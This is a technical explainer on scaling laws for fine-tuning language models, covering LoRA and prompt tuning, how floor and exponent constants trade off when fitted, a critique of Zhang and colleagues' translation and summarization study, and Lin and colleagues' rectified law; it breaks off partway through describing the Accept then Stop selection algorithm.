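# Scaling laws for fine-tuning: how model size, data and method predict the result

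## What a fine-tuning scaling law is and how it is fitted

A fine-tuning scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a pretrained language model will do after further training on a smaller dataset. Researchers obtain one by fine-tuning models of several sizes on datasets of several sizes, measuring the result of each run, and fitting a curve to the measurements. They can then use the curve to estimate how much a larger model or dataset would improve the result before doing the run.

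Language models are trained in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large, general body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples with a particular purpose, such as English sentences with their German translations. The usual measure in both stages is loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token on held-out text (text not used in training). Lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, while a probability of one quarter would give a loss of 1.39.

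Much of what follows draws on *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of translation and summarization. Each example in the study is an input joined to a target, and only the target's tokens count towards the loss.

### Three methods of fine-tuning

A model's size N is its number of weights, or parameters. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes them and trains a small number of added parameters.

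LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the best-known parameter-efficient method. For an m × n weight matrix W in the pretrained model, LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B (m × r) and A (r × n). The model then uses W + BA in place of W. The product BA has the same shape as W, but B and A together hold only r(m + n) numbers, compared with mn in W. Whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses r, which is called the rank.

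The smallest model in the Google study has internal vectors of length 2,048 and feed-forward layers of width 8,192. A matrix connecting the two holds 2,048 × 8,192 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 4, the default in that study, LoRA trains 4 × (2,048 + 8,192) = 40,960 numbers for this matrix, about 0.24% of the original count. At rank 128, the highest Zhang and colleagues tried, it trains about 1.3 million, or 7.8%.

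Prompt tuning makes no change to the weight matrices. It trains only a sequence of vectors placed before the input, which act like extra words whose numerical values can be adjusted freely. With 100 vectors of length 2,048, it trains 204,800 numbers, which Zhang and colleagues put at 0.017% of their smallest model, compared with the 0.19% that LoRA adds at rank 4.

### The law in one variable

For a fixed model and a fixed method, the loss after fine-tuning depends on the fine-tuning data size D, counted here in examples:

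L(D) = A/D^β + E

E is the floor, the fitted loss that remains however large D becomes. The term A/D^β is the reducible loss above that floor. The coefficient A, which is unrelated to LoRA's matrix A, scales this term and depends on the units of D. The exponent β determines how quickly the loss falls as D grows.

Doubling D multiplies the reducible loss by 2^−β, whatever the starting point. With β = 0.15 the factor is 0.90, so each doubling removes about 10% of the reducible loss. With β = 0.02 it is 0.986, so each doubling removes about 1.4%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, which is about 100 times as much at β = 0.15 and about 10^15 times as much at β = 0.02. In practice, more data of the same kind hardly helps when the exponent is that small.

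The formula can only describe dataset sizes above some minimum. As the dataset size D approaches zero, the predicted loss goes to infinity, but a pretrained model has a finite loss before any fine-tuning.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

The idea came from pretraining, where Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power of model size and as a power of data size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their exponents as about 0.076 and 0.095, so doubling model size lowers the loss by about 5% and doubling the data lowers it by about 6%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues proposed what became known as the Chinchilla law, which writes the loss as the sum of a model-size term, a data term and a floor. According to *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026), they took the floor to be the entropy of natural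 text. No model can get below it, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), published between those two papers, measured how much fine-tuning data pretraining is worth. They worked out how much data a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss from scratch, and used this to calculate the "effective data transferred", D_T. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) writes their formula as D_T = k·D_F^α·N^β, where D_F is the fine-tuning data size. The formula held when fine-tuning data was scarce, and pretraining in effect multiplies the fine-tuning dataset.

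Unlike pretraining, fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a lot, so much of the loss is gone before the first example. The data is also scarce and is reused many times, whereas the Chinchilla law assumes that each token is used once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out. Zhang and colleagues pretrained for a single pass over the text, then fine-tuned for as many as 100 passes over the examples. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2026), a survey by Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, lists forgetting of earlier knowledge among the problems of fine-tuning on little data. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) adds overfitting from repeated samples. Some later scaling laws have terms for forgetting or overfitting. The one-variable law has no term for repetition, and D counts only distinct examples.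 Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on a separate development set, so their curves describe the best point of each run rather than the end.

### Two ways to combine model size and data

A joint law gives the loss as a function of N and D at once. The additive form is the Chinchilla sum carried over to fine-tuning:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The multiplicative form has a single reducible term:

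L(N, D) = A/(N^α·D^β) + E

In the additive form, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model, because the data term does not contain N. In the multiplicative form, doubling D removes the same percentage of the reducible loss at every model size, so larger models gain less because they have less reducible loss. Suppose α = 0.3, β = 0.15, and a model with 1 billion parameters has a reducible loss of 0.40. Doubling the data lowers its loss by 0.04. A model with 16 billion parameters has a reducible loss of 0.17 on the same data, and doubling the data lowers its loss by only 0.017.

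The two forms also differ when data is unlimited. The additive form reduces to A/N^α + E, so small models stay worse than large ones, whereas the multiplicative form reduces to E for models of every size. A small model with unlimited examples seems unlikely to catch up completely with one sixteen times its size, so the multiplicative form is best read as a description of the data-limited regime, which Zhang and colleagues set out to study.

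They chose it because it predicted unseen runs slightly better. On English–German translation, with model size as the second variable, its average error on held-out runs was 0.0048, against 0.0079 for the additive form. On summarization the additive form had the lower error, 0.013 against 0.014, and both differences are too small to show which form is better.

In pretraining, model size and data seem to interact in the opposite way. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated from a grid of 404 pretraining configurations how the benefit of data changes with model size. They found that raising N and D together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. An additive law allows no such interaction, and the multiplicative form has one with the opposite sign. A plausible explanation is that a small model in pretraining soon lacks the capacity to use more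 text, while in fine-tuning a large model has already learned much of what the examples could teach it. None of these studies tested that explanation, but it is a reason to check the shape of a pretraining law before applying it to fine-tuning.

### Fitting the constants

Fitting a scaling law starts with fine-tuning runs across a grid of model sizes and dataset sizes. Zhang and colleagues used models of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters. For LoRA and prompt tuning, they used eleven dataset sizes between 8,000 and 100,000 examples. They ran each setting three times on different random subsets of the data and averaged the results, because the choice of subset adds noise when there are only a few thousand examples.

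Poorly tuned training settings, such as the learning rate, can obscure or distort a scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted pretraining laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many settings they tried at each size. With 4 settings they saw no law, with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably, and only with 256 did they get an accurate one. Zhang and colleagues searched for the learning rate and batch size on their 1-billion-parameter model and used the same values for the larger ones. If those values suited the 16-billion-parameter model badly, they would distort the fitted exponent for model size. This may be less of a problem because Lourie and colleagues found that larger models are less sensitive to such settings, although they measured this in pretraining.

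After measuring the losses, the next step is to choose how to score a candidate curve. Ordinary least squares adds up the squared gaps between the curve and the data, so one failed run can pull the whole curve towards it. Most recent work follows Hoffmann and colleagues in using the Huber error instead. For a gap z, this error is z²/2 when |z| is at most a small threshold δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) beyond that, so the penalty for large gaps grows linearly rather than quadratically. With the common choice δ = 0.001, a run that misses the curve by 0.05 adds about 1/25 as much to the total error as it would if z²/2 were used for every gap. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the gap between the logarithms of predicted and observed loss, whereas the joint fit of Zhang and colleagues uses the losses themselves.

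An optimizer, usually L-BFGS, then adjusts the constants to minimize the total error. L-BFGS starts from a guess and stops at a nearby local minimum, but the error has more than one, so researchers run it from many starting points and keep the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, list Hoffmann's original starting values: five for log E, six for the logarithm of each coefficient and five for each exponent. Combining these values gives 4,500 starting points for the additive joint law.

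Even so, the best fit found may not be the best possible one. Mlodozeniec and Frei built a slower search that can prove how close a fit is to the optimum, and ran it on four published sets of pretraining runs. Fits from a near-standard grid of starting points had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. According to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), the optimizer, the error function and the starting points can each change the fitted law. The published fits compared in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) differ in all three, and some of the papers listed there never validated their law.

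To validate a fitted curve, the researcher sets some runs aside before fitting, preferably the largest, and checks the curve against them. Zhang and colleagues held out the 16-billion-parameter model and the largest dataset of each series. A close fit to the runs inside the grid can't replace this test, because the error can be greater on larger runs. On a second grid of 134 pretraining runs, Videau and colleagues found that the additive law explained 99.2% of the variance inside the fitted range, with an average error of 0.8%, but the average error was 5.2% on three runs larger in both model size and data.

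### Why the floor and the exponent trade off

A law can also pass through every measured point and still have the wrong constants. Over a short range of D, a curve with a low floor and a small exponent looks almost the same as one with a high floor and a large exponent, because both can match the height and average slope of the data. The curves differ noticeably only in how they bend, and seeing that difference requires measurements over a long range of D.

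Here are two invented laws for the same model and task. Curve 1 is L = 1.99/D^0.15 + 1.00. Curve 2 is L = 4.18/D^0.285 + 1.20. Its exponent is nearly twice that of Curve 1, and its floor is 0.20 higher. The hypothetical experiments cover 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

| Fine-tuning examples | Curve 1 | Curve 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.500 | 1.503 | 0.003 |
| 30,000 | 1.424 | 1.421 | 0.003 |
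| 100,000 | 1.354 | 1.357 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.251 | 1.282 | 0.031 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.177 | 1.242 | 0.065 |

Inside the range, the curves differ by about 0.003, and few of the held-out errors Zhang and colleagues report are smaller than that. Ordinary noise between runs could make either curve fit better. At ten million examples, the gap is about twenty times wider. Reaching a loss of 1.20 would take about 4.5 million examples under Curve 1 but would be impossible with any amount of data under Curve 2.

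Real fits behave in the same way. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the losses of six Pythia models with and without a floor, and the exponent changes by nearly a factor of two. When Lourie and colleagues repeated a fit on independent samples of 128 runs each, the curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied greatly. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured the effect on forecasts. For four sets of real runs, they found curves that fitted at least as well as the standard fit and extended them to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute these curves predicted for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the standard fit was not optimal.

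These are all pretraining results, and fine-tuning fits are probably even less reliable. Pretraining grids often span a factor of a hundred or more in data, while the LoRA and prompt-tuning runs of Zhang and colleagues span a factor of about twelve. They tried to stabilize the fit by pooling the runs that varied model size with those that varied pretraining data, estimating β and E from the pooled runs, and holding both fixed while refitting the other constants. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) estimates seven constants from 100 configurations. It first fits simple curves to slices of the grid, then uses them to keep one exponent within a reasonable range.

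Sharing the constants did not remove the problem. For the same summarization task, the fitted floor is 0.98 under full fine-tuning and 0.0005 under prompt tuning, and a floor that close to zero would mean that the reference summaries are almost perfectly predictable. In all three tasks, full fine-tuning has both the highest floor and the steepest data exponent, a pattern the trade-off alone would produce. Full fine-tuning may well gain more from data than LoRA does, but probably by less than the fitted exponents imply. Predicted losses close to the measured range depend far less on how the fit divides the loss between floor and exponent, so they are more reliable than either constant.

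## Translation and summarization from 1 to 16 billion parameters: a joint law for model size and data

Zhang and colleagues at Google made the first broad attempt to fit scaling laws to fine-tuning. In the closest earlier work, Hernandez and colleagues fine-tuned only on Python code, and they warned that their power law might not hold for other kinds of data or for supervised tasks, in which a model learns to produce a given target from an input. Their law expressed the value of pretraining as an amount of data. Zhang and colleagues instead predict the loss itself, for three tasks and three methods. Their largest model has 16 billion parameters, which is unusually large for scaling research. Of the 51 papers that *(Mis)Fitting* surveys, only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion.

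### Models, tasks and runs

Zhang and colleagues pretrained two families of language models for the study, one on about 280 billion tokens of English and German text and the other on about 206 billion tokens of English and Chinese. Each family has five sizes, from 1 billion parameters and 16 layers to 16 billion parameters and 40 layers. All the models in a family were pretrained on the same text, so differences between them should come from size alone.

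Two of the three tasks are translation, from English to German (4.5 million sentence pairs) and from English to Chinese (25 million). The third is summarization of 1.1 million articles in English, German, French and Spanish. The summarization runs start from the English–German models, so French and Spanish are largely new to the base model.

Each experiment varies the amount of fine-tuning data and one other factor (model size, pretraining data or number of added parameters), because running every combination would have taken too much compute. Only the model-size experiments use models larger than 1 billion parameters. The researchers varied pretraining data by using checkpoints saved partway through pretraining. They varied the number of added parameters by setting the LoRA rank between 4 and 128 or the prompt length between 50 and 600 vectors.

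The experiments used more data for full fine-tuning than for LoRA or prompt tuning. LoRA and prompt tuning used 8,000 to 100,000 examples in every task. Full fine-tuning used 100,000 to 4.5 million examples for English–German, 1 million to 25 million for English–Chinese, and 100,000 to 900,000 for summarization. The ranges meet only at 100,000 examples for English–German and summarization, and they don't overlap at all for English–Chinese, which makes it harder to compare the methods.

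Zhang and colleagues held out the largest model, the largest datasets, the highest LoRA rank and the longest prompt. The held-out checkpoint for pretraining data is a weaker test. For the English–German family, that checkpoint is at 209 billion tokens in a series that runs from 84 to 283 billion, so predicting its result only requires interpolation.

The numbers that the paper calls perplexity must be losses. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and can never be below 1, but the fitted law gives 0.80 for LoRA on the 16-billion-parameter English–German model with 100,000 examples. LoRA runs stopped after 100 passes over the data or 200,000 steps of 16 examples, whichever came first, so runs on 30,000 examples made the full 100 passes and runs on 100,000 made at most 32. If the runs on larger datasets stopped too early, the fitted exponent for data would be too small.

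### Reading the exponents

The joint law has the multiplicative form A/(N^α·D^β) + E. In the other two experiments, N is replaced by the number of pretraining tokens in one and the number of added parameters in the other. For a given task and method, all three versions share β and E.

| Task and method | Model size | Pretraining data | Added parameters | Fine-tuning data | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
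| English–German, full | 0.52 | 0.21 | – | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| English–German, LoRA | 0.36 | 0.18 | −0.0017 | 0.081 | 0.62 |
| English–German, prompt | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.0027 | 0.051 | 0.62 |
| English–Chinese, full | 0.34 | 0.17 | – | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| English–Chinese, LoRA | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.0044 | 0.025 | 0.73 |
| English–Chinese, prompt | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.0019 | 0.015 | 0.77 |
| Summarization, full | 0.24 | 0.11 | – | 0.087 | 0.98 |
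| Summarization, LoRA | 0.11 | 0.073 | 0.00022 | 0.030 | 0.20 |
| Summarization, prompt | 0.10 | 0.069 | 0.0026 | 0.025 | 0.0005 |

For English–German translation under full fine-tuning, doubling the model size removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and doubling the fine-tuning data removes about 10%. With LoRA, the figures are 22% and 5.5%. Data matters least in English–Chinese translation with prompt tuning, where doubling it removes only 1% of the reducible loss.

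The fitted floor and exponents trade off against each other, so percentages of reducible loss can mislead, most clearly in summarization. There, the data exponent for full fine-tuning is nearly three times the one for LoRA, but LoRA has far more reducible loss because its fitted floor is so low. For a 1-billion-parameter model with 100,000 examples, the fitted laws therefore predict similar reductions in loss from doubling the data, about 0.05 under full fine-tuning and 0.04 under LoRA.

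The ratio of the two exponents, α/β, is more reliable because the floor cancels out of it. In a multiplicative law, this ratio equals the slope of the loss in log N divided by its slope in log D, and doubling N lowers the loss as much as multiplying D by 2^(α/β). On English–German, doubling the model size lowers the loss as much as using about 11 times as much data under full fine-tuning, 22 times under LoRA and 230 times under prompt tuning. Hernandez and colleagues found a smaller advantage for model size in transfer from English text to Python, where a model ten times larger had the same effect as about 100 times as much data, or roughly four times as much per doubling.

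In all three tasks the ratio is higher for LoRA and prompt tuning than for full fine-tuning. This makes sense because both methods freeze the pretrained weights and rely on the abilities the model gained in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap between full fine-tuning and the other methods narrowed as the models grew.

Model size has a larger exponent than pretraining data in all nine rows. Doubling either one roughly doubles pretraining compute, so for these tasks a larger model is the better use of compute. Using intermediate checkpoints probably inflates the exponent for pretraining data. The learning rate falls gradually during pretraining, and a checkpoint taken before it has finished falling is usually worse than a model whose whole schedule was planned for that many tokens. This affects the early checkpoints but not the last one, which steepens the curve. The advantage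 of model size may still not carry over to open-ended writing, where Zhang and colleagues expect larger and more varied pretraining data to matter more. A law with a positive exponent also cannot describe cases in which extra pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune.

The number of added parameters had almost no effect. Raising the LoRA rank from 4 to 128 trains 32 times as many parameters, but by the fitted exponents it lowers the reducible loss by only 1.5% on English–Chinese and less than 0.1% on summarization, and it raises the loss by 0.6% on English–German. Longer prompts made training unstable. These flat results may reflect the training settings more than the rank, since Zhang and colleagues expected careful tuning to help.

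### How well the multiplicative form holds up

The main evidence for the multiplicative form over the additive one is its lower held-out error for model size on English–German translation. About two thirds of that advantage comes from full fine-tuning, where the multiplicative form has an error of 0.0052 and the additive form 0.012. The rest comes from prompt tuning, where the errors are 0.0043 and 0.0076. For LoRA, the additive form is slightly better, at 0.0045 against 0.0047.

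On summarization, the additive form has the lower average error for model size, pretraining data (0.005 against 0.007) and added parameters (0.004 against 0.0055). Across all nine combinations of task and factor, the multiplicative form has the lower error in five. It also has one fewer constant, which is a reason to prefer it when the errors are so similar. But these results are weak evidence that model size and data interact in the way the multiplicative form describes.

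Later work on continued pretraining, in which a model is trained further on a large second body of text, also gives mixed evidence on whether the terms should be multiplied or added. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) multiplies the terms for first-stage and second-stage tokens, but for a fixed amount of first-stage training it requires the loss to follow the additive Chinchilla law in model size and second-stage tokens. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* adds separate terms for model size and for each of two data stages. This additive law was fitted on 75 configurations and had an average error below 2% on 25 others at a model size left out of the fit. The paper presents it as a law for a finite range, not an asymptotic one, and the same caution applies to both the multiplicative and additive forms here.

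Another limitation is that the study fits only two factors at a time. A different group, Zhang, Yu and colleagues, argue in *Scaling Law for Multimodal Large Language Model Supervised Fine-Tuning* that for models that also process images, the combination of model size, pretraining tokens and fine-tuning tokens makes it hard to directly calculate the best use of a compute budget.

The part of the law that depends only on data is less disputed. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to a fixed base model, treats model size as part of the coefficient, and uses the resulting curves to decide how much data to draw from each domain.

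### The failed forecast at 16 billion parameters

The law did worst when extrapolated to the largest English–Chinese model. The held-out error for model size was 0.026 under LoRA and 0.019 under prompt tuning, about four to six times the errors on English–German. An error of 0.026 is large compared with the effects the law is supposed to predict. For LoRA on the 16-billion-parameter model, going from 8,000 to 100,000 examples should lower the loss by only about 0.022. Doubling the model from 8 to 16 billion parameters should lower it by about 0.08.

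Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the fit used only four model sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, which is very little to extrapolate from. Second, the 16-billion-parameter English–Chinese model seems to have been poor. Its loss after pretraining was already worse than a simple scaling law for pretraining predicted, perhaps because training was unstable, and they think fine-tuning amplified the mismatch.

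The other results give some support to the idea that the base model is faulty. Full fine-tuning started from the same model and had an error of only 0.0075. Because it updates every weight, it can presumably repair some of the damage, which LoRA and prompt tuning cannot do. The additive form also failed, with an error of 0.029 under LoRA, so the choice of formula is not the main cause.

But a bad English–Chinese model cannot explain the LoRA error for model size on summarization, which was nearly as large (0.022), because summarization uses the English–German family. The remaining explanations are the small number of model sizes or something else that changes with scale, most obviously the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues chose their learning rates at 1 billion parameters and used them for all five sizes (0.001 for full fine-tuning, 0.01 for LoRA and 0.3 for prompt tuning). *(Mis)Fitting*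 points out that the best learning rate generally changes with model size. If 0.01 was too high for LoRA on the largest model, that model would do worse than the law predicts, and the experiments could not distinguish this from a real limit on scaling.

*(Mis)Fitting* found no consensus on how far one can safely extrapolate, even in pretraining. In this study, extrapolating across just one doubling of model size, from 8 to 16 billion parameters, produced errors as large as the effect of data.

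### Where one method overtakes another

Zhang and colleagues use critical data sizes to work out which method will give the lowest loss on a fixed dataset. The critical size for two methods is the number of examples at which their fitted laws give the same loss, so one method is better below it and the other above it. Because the two laws have different floors, this number has no simple formula, and Zhang and colleagues found it numerically for each base model.

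The critical sizes varied so much between tasks that the size for one task does not predict the size for another. The paper's general advice is to use LoRA or prompt tuning with a few thousand examples, LoRA with somewhat more, and full fine-tuning with millions.

The comparison depends heavily on extrapolation. On English–German and summarization, the ranges of dataset sizes for full fine-tuning and LoRA overlap only at 100,000 examples, which is the smallest dataset for one method and the held-out dataset for the other. On English–Chinese, the ranges do not overlap. With the printed constants, full fine-tuning overtakes LoRA on the 1-billion-parameter English–Chinese model at about 200,000 examples, where neither method was run.

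Taken literally, the fitted laws also contradict the advice. LoRA has a lower floor than full fine-tuning in all three tasks, so it would do better with unlimited data. This doesn't matter in practice, because on English–Chinese LoRA would need roughly 10^24 examples just to reach the floor of full fine-tuning. The fitted floors are also too uncertain to support such a forecast.

A more practical check is to calculate the curves for one case. For English–German at 1 billion parameters, the printed constants give:

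- full fine-tuning: L = 1.2×10^5/(N^0.52·D^0.15) + 0.75, which becomes 2.51/D^0.15 + 0.75
- LoRA: L = 2.1×10^3/(N^0.36·D^0.081) + 0.62, which becomes 1.21/D^0.081 + 0.62

On these two curves, LoRA has the lower loss at every dataset size. Full fine-tuning comes closest at about 300 million examples, where its loss is 0.016 higher. If the constants were exact, there would be no critical size, and full fine-tuning would never be worth using on this model.

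However, the paper rounds most of the constants to two digits. An exponent printed as 0.52 could be anything from 0.515 to 0.525, and raising a billion to those two powers gives results that differ by 23%. With one million examples, rounding alone allows a loss between 1.00 and 1.15 for full fine-tuning and between 0.96 and 1.08 for LoRA, so either method could have the lower loss.

The same thing has happened with Hoffmann's much better-known pretraining law. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's runs from a published plot and found that the published formula fitted them badly. One reason was that the paper gave the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. Restoring the missing digits closed most of the gap in fit between the published law and the law they fitted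 themselves. Another reason was that the original optimizer had stopped too early.

For the fine-tuning laws, another table in the paper makes it possible to recover some of the lost digits. Suppose two methods have equal reducible loss. Setting A₁/(N^α₁·D^β₁) equal to A₂/(N^α₂·D^β₂) and solving for D gives

D = H·N^γ, with H = (A₁/A₂)^(1/(β₁−β₂)) and γ = (α₂−α₁)/(β₁−β₂)

This is not the critical size, because the floors still differ. But Zhang and colleagues list H and γ for every pair of methods, presumably calculated from the unrounded constants. For full fine-tuning compared with LoRA on English–German, they give H = 2×10^24 and γ = −2.4, while the rounded constants give about 3×10^25 and −2.3.

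Small changes to the constants remove the discrepancy. For example, it disappears with α = 0.5247 and β = 0.153 for full fine-tuning, and A = 2,135 and α = 0.3551 for LoRA, if the other constants stay as printed. All four values round to the ones in the paper. The table compares the losses they give with those from the printed constants.

| Fine-tuning examples | Full, printed | LoRA, printed | Full, adjusted | LoRA, adjusted |
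|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| 100,000 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 4,500,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.01 |

With the adjusted constants, full fine-tuning overtakes LoRA at about 50,000 examples and is 0.04 ahead at one million. Other sets of constants fit the printed values equally well and give a crossover between about 20,000 and nearly 200,000 examples.

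The experiment on LoRA rank supports the adjustment. It used the same 1-billion-parameter model, so at rank 4 its law should give nearly the same curve as the model-size law. The rank law's coefficient is 1.4, and rounding hardly affects it because the exponent for rank is almost zero. At 1 billion parameters, the adjusted model-size law has a coefficient of 1.36, which is closer to 1.4 than the printed law's 1.21.

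So the advice to use full fine-tuning with millions of examples is probably right for these models as they were trained, even though the printed constants imply the opposite. The critical sizes are much less reliable, because the adjusted curves are within 0.02 of each other around 100,000 examples, and an error of 0.01 in either one can move the crossing by tens of thousands of examples. Each method also had a single learning rate, and a better one for LoRA could shift its whole curve.

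### Loss and the quality of the output

A lower loss is useful only if it comes with better translations and summaries. To check whether it does, Zhang and colleagues scored the fine-tuned models' translations with BLEURT, a trained model that rates how well an output matches a reference translation. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words an output shares with the reference summary.

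They then calculated the correlation between loss and score in each experiment. A value of −1 would mean that the score rises in a straight line as the loss falls. Of the 24 correlations, 22 lie between −0.79 and −0.995. All nine LoRA correlations are −0.84 or stronger. Loss is therefore usually a good guide to quality in these tasks, across the models and datasets studied.

The two exceptions are prompt length on English–Chinese, at −0.643, and model size under full fine-tuning on English–German, at −0.184. The second is awkward for the scaling law because the loss falls faster in this setting than anywhere else in the study, with the steepest exponents for both model size and data, yet the translation score is only weakly correlated with it. Zhang and colleagues mention exceptions but do not explain this one. The cause could be a few anomalous runs or a score that levels off while the loss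 keeps falling, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

High correlations over a wide range are also weak evidence about small differences. An experiment with models from 1 to 16 billion parameters will show a strong correlation as long as the large models are clearly better than the small ones. This does not mean that a method with a loss 0.02 lower will produce better translations, and differences of about that size decide which method does better near a critical data size.

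The fine-tuning method also affects what the model can do outside its fine-tuning task. Zhang and colleagues tested the translation models on other source languages, such as Hindi, Turkish and Polish, but kept the target language the same. Fine-tuning sometimes improved these translations, though their quality was lower overall. LoRA and prompt tuning generally did better than full fine-tuning, particularly on large models.

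They also tested few-shot ability, meaning how well a model learns a task from a few examples in its input. With one or five examples, full fine-tuning made performance worse in most cases, and more fine-tuning data often made it worse still. LoRA and prompt tuning preserved most of the ability at every model size. A larger dataset can therefore lower the loss on the fine-tuning task while weakening the pretrained model's few-shot ability, and a law fitted only to that loss does not measure this effect.

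## Thirty open models on small datasets: predicting a full run from cheap ones

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, most people who fine-tune a model do not pretrain it themselves. They choose among released models that differ in design and pretraining as well as size, and they may have only a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning every candidate on the full dataset would show which is best, but it would take too much compute. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tries to predict the results of those full runs from runs on small subsets of the data.

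The 30 models have between 100 million and 7 billion parameters and include GPT-2, OPT, Cerebras-GPT, T5 and BART. The three tasks were English–Chinese translation (WMT19), summarization (Gigaword), and FLAN, a mixture of many tasks phrased as instructions. The dataset sizes range from 200 to 1,638,400 examples, each twice the previous one.

All the runs used full fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for each model, which removes one of the main doubts about the Google results. They also repeated each setting three times on different random subsets.

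### The slow start

A pure power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. For many of the 30 models, however, the loss fell slowly over the first few hundred or few thousand examples, then faster, and then settled into a nearly straight line. Lin and colleagues call the slow stretch the pre-power phase and the straighter one the power phase. They think earlier work missed the slow stretch because its datasets were too large. The smallest dataset in the study by Hernandez and colleagues, for example, had on the order of 100,000 examples.

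The one-variable law A/D^β + E cannot produce this shape. Its slope on logarithmic axes is

slope = −β · (A/D^β) / (A/D^β + E)

The fraction is the reducible share of the loss. It is close to 1 when D is small and shrinks as D grows, so the slope moves steadily from about −β towards zero, and the curve can flatten but never steepen. Lin and colleagues prove the same for the more general form (B/D^β + E)^α, where the outer power only multiplies the slope by α.

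Their replacement, the rectified law, adds one term to the denominator:

L(D) = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

The term D_l, called the pre-learned data size, represents what the model already learned about the task during pretraining. It is similar to Hernandez and colleagues' "effective data transferred". While D^β is small compared with D_l, new examples hardly change the denominator and the loss falls slowly. Unlike the older formula, the law also gives a finite loss, B/D_l + E, before any fine-tuning.

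The formula adds D_l to D^β rather than to D, so D_l is not a number of examples, despite its name. Pretraining adds as much to the denominator as D_l^(1/β) examples would.

The slope of the rectified law is steepest at

D = (D_l² + B·D_l/E)^(1/(2β))

For an invented model with D_l = 50, β = 0.5, B = 100 and E = 1, the bracket is 2,500 + 5,000 and the outer power is 1, so the turning point is at 7,500 examples. Pretraining is equivalent to 50² = 2,500 fine-tuning examples. The model's loss is 3.00 before fine-tuning and then falls as follows.

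| Fine-tuning examples | Loss | Fall in loss if the data doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.56 | 5.1% |
| 800 | 2.28 | 7.3% |
| 3,200 | 1.94 | 8.7% |
| 12,800 | 1.61 | 8.5% |
| 51,200 | 1.36 | 6.7% |
| 204,800 | 1.20 | 4.5% |
| 819,200 | 1.10 | 2.7% |

Someone who stopped at 800 examples would underestimate the benefit of collecting more. The table also shows that the power phase is only roughly straight. The curve begins to flatten towards its floor after the turning point, and in this example the flattening is obvious by 200,000 examples.

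### How much better the rectified law fits

The root-mean-square error of the fit, averaged over all models and tasks, was 0.007 for the rectified law and 0.036 for the older one. Both have four constants, so the improvement does not come from extra flexibility. But these errors measure how closely each curve passes through the points used to fit it, about fifteen per model and task, not how well it predicts held-out points.

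The improvement is also uneven. These are the errors on translation for two model families:

| Model | Older law | Rectified law |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT, 111 million | 0.113 | 0.010 |
| Cerebras-GPT, 1.3 billion | 0.062 | 0.013 |
| Cerebras-GPT, 2.7 billion | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| OPT, 350 million | 0.085 | 0.014 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 0.060 | 0.023 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 0.009 | 0.007 |

For the largest model in each family, the older law fits almost as well as the rectified law, probably because these models learned enough in pretraining to be past the slow stretch at 200 examples. Factors other than size also matter, since the older law has an error of 0.128 on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. But the correction probably matters less for today's larger models, except on unfamiliar tasks. It also matters less on easy tasks such as summarization, where the errors average about 0.005 for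 the rectified law and 0.011 for the older one.

Lin and colleagues noticed that almost all the models entered the power phase once their loss fell below 2.2. They don't explain this threshold, and there may be no explanation. They average the loss over tokens, and the 30 models don't all divide text into tokens in the same way, so a loss of 2.2 isn't comparable across all of them.

### Accept then Stop

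The selection algorithm, Accept then Stop, doesn't fit the rectified law at all. It uses the idea of two phases to decide which cheap runs to trust, then draws a straight line through them. For each candidate model, it works like this:

1. Fine-tune the model on the largest subset the budget allows and record the loss.
2. Halve the subset, fine-tune the original model again, and repeat until there are three losses.
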